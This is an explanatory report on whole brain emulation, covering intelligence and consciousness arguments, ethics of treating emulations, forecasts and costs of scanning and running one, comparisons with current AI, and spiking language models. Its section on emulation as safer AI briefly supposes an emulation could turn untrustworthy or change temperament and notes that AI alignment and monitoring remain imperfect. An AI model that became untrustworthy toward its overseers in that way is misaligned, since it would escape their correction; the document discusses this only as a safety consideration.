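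A copy of a particular person must meet a higher standard than a generic human-like brain, because it has to reproduce that person's temperament. A generic brain could be intelligent even if its temperament differed from that of everyone whose data went into it. Shores also argues that a copy would diverge from its original over time. Some divergence is unavoidable because the two would have different experiences, but it would not prevent the copy from being intelligent.

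### A body and an upbringing

Some philosophers think the body is part of the mind. On this view, moving around is part of thinking rather than just useful for it, so a brain in a vat would not be enough. Mandelbaum, who is sceptical of brain emulation on other grounds, doesn't consider this a deep obstacle. The view restricts the surroundings an emulation needs, not the hardware it can run on. Anyone able to copy a whole brain could presumably also supply senses, movement and some objects to interact with.

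An emulation would need some kind of input. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. They propose connecting the brain model to a simulated body in a virtual world or to a robot. The simulated body and a convincing world would together need less than a thousandth of the computing power they estimate for a spiking model of the brain. The world needn't be perfectly accurate, because people who aren't paying attention can miss a 20 per cent change in an object's length.

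Connecting the emulated brain to a body could still cause problems. The spinal cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, but it does some learning itself. An emulated person with a generic spinal cord might be almost paralysed for months while the brain and cord adapted to each other. This need not reduce the person's intelligence, since people with spinal injuries don't lose theirs.

A generic simulated brain that researchers built from statistics would have to grow up, whereas a good enough copy of an adult's brain would already contain the results of that person's childhood, including language.

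To grow up, a simulated child's brain would need people to talk to as well as working plasticity. Speeding up the simulation wouldn't remove this need, because a brain running ten times faster than real time would hear its human teachers speaking at a tenth of normal speed. Simulated teachers could keep pace, but someone would have to build them first. Even an accurate copy of an adult brain would not be generally intelligent if its synapses were frozen.

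### Copying a brain without understanding it

The New Atlantis lists four things researchers would have to know before they could emulate a mind: its program, the basic instructions that make up the program, the parts of the brain that carry out those instructions, and which physical properties of those parts make no difference. If they do need to know the program, emulating the mind is no easier than explaining it.

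Sandberg and Bostrom disagree about the program because they think the right parts and interactions are enough. If the brain combines the colour and shape of an object by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm, a model with the right neurons and connections would produce the rhythm and combine the features, even if its makers had never heard of the theory. According to the essay, though, a completely accurate model of the brain wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to understand the mind. Newton wouldn't necessarily have discovered his laws by perfectly simulating a falling apple.

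Not understanding the brain wouldn't stop a correct copy from working, but it would make an incorrect copy very hard to repair. Similarly, someone who copies a letter in an unknown language can reproduce every mark but can't tell whether a smudge has changed the meaning. If an emulated person couldn't form sentences, the cause might be a scanning error, a missing chemical, a wrong learning rule or a fault in the simulated ears, and the model's makers would have little idea where to look. Just 20 uncertain yes-or-no modelling choices would produce about a million combinations, and testing each one properly could take days.

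Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulating a brain requires some understanding of it, both to recognise which data matter and to test the result. Modellers could start with simpler animals and compare each type of simulated cell and each small circuit with recordings before assembling a whole brain. This would reveal many local faults, but it could miss faults that appear only when the parts work together or that affect only uniquely human abilities.

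A brain emulation that nobody understood would be hard to improve. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the result more intelligent. Researchers might be able to run the emulation faster or modify it, but accurate copying alone would lead only to human-level intelligence.

### Intelligence and consciousness

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated brain needn't understand anything, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn anything. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that copies the connections in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces correct answers in Chinese, but Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand the language.

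Chalmers replies that whether a simulation shares a property with the thing it simulates depends on the property. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, because wetness depends on what a thing is made of, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how a thing is organised. He thinks consciousness also depends on organisation, and defends this view with a thought experiment.

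Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a tiny part of one, would end a rich experience. If it faded gradually, the person might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked the same as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible, so he concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

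The argument is persuasive if one trusts people to notice large changes in their own experience. But it rests on the assumption that artificial parts can do everything the neurons did, so it doesn't support the premises about computation and detail. The person's reports can't show whether the experience faded, because they would be the same in either case.

Mandelbaum regards the opposing view, that consciousness depends on the brain's specific biology, as unproven but still a serious possibility. Its supporters cite an experiment in which people briefly see 12 letters in three rows of four. People asked to report all the letters can name only three or four, but people asked afterwards for a single row can name three or four from that row, whichever row it is. Supporters conclude that people consciously see more than they can report, which would be a problem for theories that equate consciousness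 with information being available for report. Other philosophers interpret the experiment differently.

Mandelbaum then argues that consciousness could affect what an emulation can do. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires. It would then have no reason to work on a problem, or even to think. Calculators do useful things without wanting to, but he attributes this to the people who design and use them.

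The worry that a simulation would lack motivation is serious for a model that includes only a wiring diagram, because the diagram omits many of the chemicals involved in motivation. It applies much less to a faithful emulation. When a person gets up to work on a problem, activity in neurons moves the muscles. An emulation that reproduced all the causes of this activity would get up and work too, whatever it felt. If it sat idle, it would be missing something that affects behaviour, so it would not be faithful.

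Searle's argument about understanding and Chalmers's about consciousness do not settle what a brain simulation could do. If Searle is right, a faithful emulation of an engineer might still design a sound bridge without understanding anything. An emulation with badly damaged memory circuits could be conscious, if Chalmers is right, but unable to learn. In his argument about machine intelligence, Chalmers sets such questions aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour.

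### How to treat an emulation that might be conscious

Whether an emulation is conscious matters much more for how people should treat it than for whether it is generally intelligent. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If they are right, running on a computer is not in itself a reason to deny an emulation protection. But its psychology may be impossible to verify. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a reply to Mandelbaum, predicts that an emulation would feel compelled to believe it was conscious but that everyone else would remain unsure.

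As a precaution, *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* explains that this means assuming an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. For example, if pinching a mouse's tail hurts the mouse, researchers should assume that pinching the emulated tail hurts too.

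This caution weakens one argument for emulating animals, which is that emulations could replace living animals in experiments. Under Sandberg's rule, a painful experiment would not become acceptable just because it took place on a computer. The rule is also harder to apply to an incomplete model, such as a patch of simulated cortex, because it may lack whatever allowed the original animal to feel pain.

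Anyone with access to the computer running a human emulation could also copy, change or erase it. Sandberg suggests strict privacy protection, and either legal protection for the hardware or ownership of it by the emulated person, since the hardware would in a sense be that person's body. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that laws would be enough, because the people enforcing them might abuse their power too. He points out that the main American animal welfare law excludes rats and mice, the species that researchers use most. He would let emulated people choose between competing protection agencies and let outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals, though he only sketches this proposal.

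Death would also be less clear-cut. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an emulation could have a "partial death" if it were destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only its memories since the backup. If an emulation developed a severe mental illness, and switching it off were as wrong as killing a human patient, its makers might have to keep it running at great expense with no realistic hope of a cure. Early human emulations would be especially likely to raise this problem, because researchers would probably have to run many faulty versions before they found one that worked.

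## Whether brain simulation could arrive before other AI, or speed it up

Forecasts of a simulated human brain have a poor record. In 2009 Henry Markram of the Blue Brain Project said it would be possible to build one in ten years. John Horgan quoted him in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* and replied that neuroscientists didn't yet know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out.

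Markram made a similar forecast for the Human Brain Project, a European programme he founded, which began in 2013. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, he said it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. In 2014 the project's leaders cut much of its research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million of a promised €1 billion, and it never simulated a whole human brain.

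The Human Brain Project did produce an atlas of about 200 brain structures, a model of part of the hippocampus with some 5 million neurons, and EBRAINS, a shared platform for brain data and simulation. It also led to a trial in 11 French hospitals to test whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find where a patient's seizures start. Although the original forecast was wrong, a panel for the European Commission reached a strongly positive verdict on the project and praised its contribution to neuroscience, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, competition for money encourages researchers to predict early dates, which is a reason to discount forecasts made in funding bids.

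The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as software that can build models of mouse brain tissue semi-automatically. These models represent an average mouse rather than a particular one, and are simpler in less studied regions. The project's *Press Resources* gives totals of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. The neuron count is right for a mouse, but the synapse count is only about 40 per cent of the rough estimate of 220 billion.

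The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a later date. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him how long a functioning artificial brain would take, he said he had "consistently said 2029". He thought that the neocortex repeats one module of about 100 neurons some 300 million times, and that every copy runs the same algorithm. That would require 30 billion neurons, nearly twice as many as the cortex has. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, Kurzweil thought fast computers would not be enough on their own and expected brain research to supply the software. With three years left until 2029, nobody has a working model of the human neocortex. AI has gained many human abilities without one, so his date may turn out to be more accurate than his account of how AI would get there.

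In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated the arrival of whole brain emulation many times under different assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance that it would arrive before 2064, if it is feasible at all. It tended to arrive early in the runs where a less detailed emulation was enough.

### Current dates and budgets

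Schons thinks researchers could accurately emulate a fruit fly or larval zebrafish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He stresses that these figures are optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute also estimates three to eight years for the fly and the fish, and a few decades for a human, but one of its researchers wrote the 2025 survey with Schons, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

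In his guide, Schons estimates that an insect emulation would cost about $100 million, mostly for recording and mapping 50 brains. That estimate leaves out some of the hardest work, the extra experiments needed on plasticity and neuromodulators, for which he gives no figures. He also extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. That is more than he expects the whole human emulation to cost, so his forecast depends on mapping becoming much cheaper.

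### Scanning and reconstructing a human brain

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, breaks brain emulation into steps. The first is to image the brain finely enough to see every synapse. The memo compares two methods for this, electron microscopy and expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue before imaging it.

| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | Rough cost |
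|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy at the speed already demonstrated | 900,000 | not given |
| Expansion microscopy with much faster microscopes | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The electron microscopy figure is based on a mouse brain, which 20 machines could scan in about four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so if each machine lasts four years, scanning it would take about 48,000 machines. At $1 million each, plus an equal amount for maintenance, they would cost $96 billion. But the memo gives a range of $0.5 million to $10 million per machine, and at the top of that range the total would be close to $1 trillion.

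The $4 billion estimate is less certain because it relies on microscopes that already work 56 times faster but can't yet resolve enough detail to trace neurons. Engineers would have to combine their speed with the best current methods of preparing tissue. Each round of imaging also shows only four to six kinds of molecule. If an emulation needed 20 kinds, four or five rounds could raise the cost to between $16 billion and $20 billion. Size is another difficulty, since Schons calculates that a human brain expanded 24 times in each direction would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

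People then have to correct the tracing software's mistakes. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, this took experts more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. Schons reports that a recent Google tool makes proofreading about 84 times faster, but the work would still take 3.6 billion hours, or a year for about 1.8 million people. Long fibres make the task harder. An axon one centimetre long crosses about 330,000 slices, each 30 nanometres thick, so even a 0.001 per cent chance of error per slice would produce about three mistakes.

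One way to avoid proofreading is to give every neuron its own combination of marker proteins, which software can read like a barcode anywhere along the cell. The research organisation E11 Bio is developing this for mice. But the method involves genetically engineering the neurons before the brain is scanned, and Schons warns that such shortcuts don't carry over to people. A human connectome probably needs tracing software that almost never makes mistakes.

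### Measuring how neurons respond and change

The next step is to measure the neuron behavior that the map doesn't capture. According to the memo, neurons' fast responses are probably tractable, but the critical uncertainty is how experience changes neurons over hours and days. The memo suggests growing human neurons in dishes for one to three months, stimulating them, and then preserving them to measure what changed. A million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

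Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary. If there are 1,000 types of neuron, and each needs testing under 1,000 combinations of input and chemical surroundings, that makes a million measurements. If the result also depends on 100 different earlier states of the cell, the number rises to 100 million.

Schons proposes a different approach, in which software learns to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules. Researchers would train it on small pieces of brain that they had both recorded and mapped. The size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength, which is some evidence that this could work. The approach would also avoid recording from a whole mouse brain, which Schons thinks may not be possible until late this century. He calls the approach speculative, and the recordings he suggests, about ten hours for each piece, are too short to show how connections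 grow and disappear over weeks.

Researchers would then have to test the whole process on mice. Scanning destroys the brain, so if they failed to label an important molecule beforehand, they could not label it later. The memo recommends at least one complete mouse emulation, and possibly several, before any human scan.

The memo estimates that even if an AI far more capable than people did the intellectual work, chemistry, cell growth and mouse trials would take at least six months, and more realistically over a year. Schons is more cautious about how much AI could speed up a long chain of laboratory steps. Both views make it unlikely that emulation will come first, because the memo's fast route starts only once very capable AI exists, and Schons thinks emulation is decades away. A huge increase in funding could change this, but the survey counted fewer than 500 people working specifically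 on brain emulation, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

### The cost of running one emulation

By the memo's estimate, running one human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022 with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. The estimate assumes neurons with five compartments and synapses that can learn.

| Case | Memory needed | H100s | Cost per hour |
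|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every synapse | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Delete many weak synapses | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Delete most weak synapses | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

In the memo's estimates, the computer updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, so memory determines the number of chips. If it instead updated every synapse 10,000 times a second, the emulation would need at least 400,000 H100s. The lower figures in the table also depend on modellers being able to delete weak synapses without changing how the brain behaves. According to the memo, nobody has validated this for detailed brain models. Van Albada and colleagues' work on downscaling is a reason for doubt, since removing inputs can change the correlations between neurons even when firing rates stay the same. The cautious figure of 40,000 is therefore the safest of the three.

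Schons also estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 20,000 chips, but assumes the simplest possible neurons and doesn't include the same savings. The two estimates match by coincidence, so neither is evidence for the other.

At $40,000 an hour, an emulation would cost 200 times as much as a senior professional paid $200 an hour. According to the memo, the emulation might run up to five times faster than real time, which would reduce the ratio to 40. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

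### What AI can do without simulating a brain

As of December 2026, networks trained on text, images and practice tasks do a good deal of professional work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its new model had reached 41.3 per cent.

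These systems also do original research. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and had been unsolved since 1991. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version that a computer can check.

The networks behind these results take the basic idea of simple units joined by adjustable weights from neuroscience. But their units don't spike, and they have no dendrites, no neuromodulators and no wiring copied from an animal. So a wide range of skilled work, including some that very few people can do, doesn't require these details. An emulation may still need them, and they may matter for the things people still do better than these networks.

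One of those is finishing a whole job to a professional standard, which the best model still failed to do on nearly six in ten of the freelance projects. Another is learning from little data. Schons mentions Whisper, a speech recognition program that trained on 680,000 hours of audio, or about 78 years, whereas a five-year-old already understands speech well. Brains also use very little energy. By Schons's calculation, a fruit fly uses about as much in its adult life as a modern AI chip does in a tenth of a second.

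These advantages might come from spikes, dendrites or local learning rules, or from what evolution built into the brain before birth. Nobody has shown which, so the advantages are a reason to study brains but don't identify which details AI would need to copy.

Brain simulation has no clear advantage in the computing needed to reach adult abilities. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) says that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The memo's central estimate for an emulation is about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, raising a generic human-like brain for 20 simulated years would take nearly 4 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming the first attempt worked.

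### Emulation as a safer kind of AI

Some people favour emulation for its safety rather than its speed. Developers have to train values into an ordinary AI and can't be sure they have succeeded, whereas a faithful emulation of a person would start with that person's values. Its makers could choose someone widely trusted, run several copies, and have them work on making other AI safe. The makers might also enhance the emulation gradually until it was more capable than any human. Schons says hopes like these first drew him to the subject, though the pace of AI development has made him less certain of them.

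The argument works only if the emulation is a very accurate copy of a particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't inherit anyone's proven good character. Even a copy of one person could go wrong, because drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably alter mood, memory and personality, and according to the memo, slightly incorrect rules for how synapses change might have similar effects. The emulation could seem normal for a few minutes and then become confused or develop a different temperament. Gradual enhancement would add to the risk, because making someone much more intelligent changes them far more than a dose of medicine does.

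A person might also not stay trustworthy after waking up as software that others could copy, pause or speed up. The memo argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have tested the model far more thoroughly. But methods for aligning and monitoring AI models are still imperfect, which weakens the comparison. An emulation would also be at least as easy to inspect as any other program, although its makers might not understand what they saw.

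Timing is the more serious objection. If ordinary AI comes first and costs far less to run, developers will have little reason to wait for a slower and more expensive emulation. An emulation could then help only if governments held back other AI while researchers finished the emulation. The memo puts the chance that emulations are useful and countries agree on such a moratorium at about 1 per cent. This is a rough guess, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

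### Whether partial success would speed up other AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a true human emulation would be very valuable but argues that the intermediate results could speed up AI. Long before researchers could copy a whole person, they would have accurate models of single neurons, small circuits or the rules by which synapses learn. AI companies could use whatever made their systems more capable and ignore the rest. The essay assumes that faster AI progress raises the risk of human extinction, so it predicts that a project would do harm if it got between 5 and 95 per cent of the way.

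Neither secrecy nor leaving out long-term learning is a good way to avoid this. The project would be hard to keep secret because it would need many specialists over many years, and people change jobs and talk. Without long-term learning, the emulation would behave like a person for only a minute or so, which according to the essay would make it no more useful than a language model.

The essay also argues against using machine learning to fill gaps in the biological data. If researchers don't know how a synapse changes overnight, they could train the emulation until it performs well on memory tests. They would probably find a rule that works, but it may not be the one human brains use. The emulation would become more capable without becoming more human, which weakens the argument that its values can be trusted.

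The memo reaches a very different conclusion about the size of the danger. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of what the world spends each year on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

So $100 million of emulation funding would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The 3 per cent is a judgement based partly on history. Neuroscience directly inspired the first artificial neural networks and the convolutional networks used for images, but the memo finds no meaningful contribution to the transformer, the design behind most language models, or to most other recent advances. The memo also considers a scenario in which neuroscience has a 20 per cent chance each decade of a breakthrough that advances AI by five years. Its average contribution would then rise to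 10 per cent, and the $100 million would save about two and a half days.

The essay doesn't rely on past contributions to AI from neuroscience, which it says hasn't yet got far enough to offer much. The memo also treats emulation funding as average neuroscience funding, but a project aimed directly at the brain's learning rules might be much more likely to find something important. If $100 million raised the chance of the five-year discovery by just one percentage point, the expected effect would be 18 days. That figure is no better supported than the memo's, but it shows that the disagreement is mainly about how likely a single project is to find something that AI developers can't find more quickly themselves.

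Recent progress supports the memo on this point, because AI has advanced very quickly without such discoveries. The essay's worry is strongest for research on how neurons learn and weakest for mapping their connections, and its author partly accepts that mapping could be beneficial. The expected benefits of emulation funding are also small. By the memo's estimate, $100 million would bring human emulation forward by only about nine days.

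### Language models that use spikes

Some engineers already borrow features of the brain without trying to emulate it. *SpikingBrain* (Pan et al., 2026) describes a family of language models, first released in 2025, whose units communicate in spikes. An ordinary unit might pass on a value of 3.2, which the next unit multiplies by a weight of 0.5. In the simplest spiking version, the unit rounds the value to three spikes, and the receiver adds 0.5 three times. A value of 0.2 rounds to no spikes, so the receiver does nothing. Representing values by the number of spikes resembles a rate code. It saves energy because additions use less than multiplications, and a receiver that gets no spikes uses hardly any on a chip designed for spiking.

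*SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) lists the first version's other components. One is a form of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, that needs less computation for long texts. Another is a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network work on each word. Both have loose parallels in the brain, but ordinary language models use them too. The SpikingBrain models have no connectome or dendrites, and nothing like the chemistry of a biological synapse.

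Pan et al. report performance comparable to ordinary open models after training on about 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very little for a language model. But they started by converting existing models that had already learned from far more text without spikes. The result shows that spikes can preserve abilities a network already has, which is much easier than producing them in the first place.

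The 7-billion-parameter version starts answering more than 100 times sooner when given a text of 4 million tokens. Most of that gain probably comes from a form of attention that needs less computation. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work with ordinary attention, but only doubles it with this form. The spiking scheme leaves about 69 per cent of the possible spikes silent, and *SpikingBrain2.0* reports a theoretical energy saving of more than 40-fold, which a standard AI chip wouldn't deliver.

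Huang et al. (2026), in *SpikingMamba*, trained a spiking network with 1.3 billion parameters to imitate Mamba, a language model that keeps a running summary of fixed size as it reads text. The spiking network was 4.76 times as energy-efficient as Mamba, but its accuracy was 4.78 per cent lower. Further training by trial and error narrowed the gap to 2.23 per cent.

The newer SpikingBrain 2.0 has 5 billion parameters. *SpikingBrain 2.0 Breaks Long‑Sequence and Low‑Power Bottlenecks in Brain‑Inspired LLMs*, by Data Party THU, reports that it matches Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. That would be a good result for a small model, but Qwen-3 dates from 2025 and was well behind the leading systems by the end of 2026. Spikes may help language models save energy, but so far there is no sign that they make the models more intelligent.
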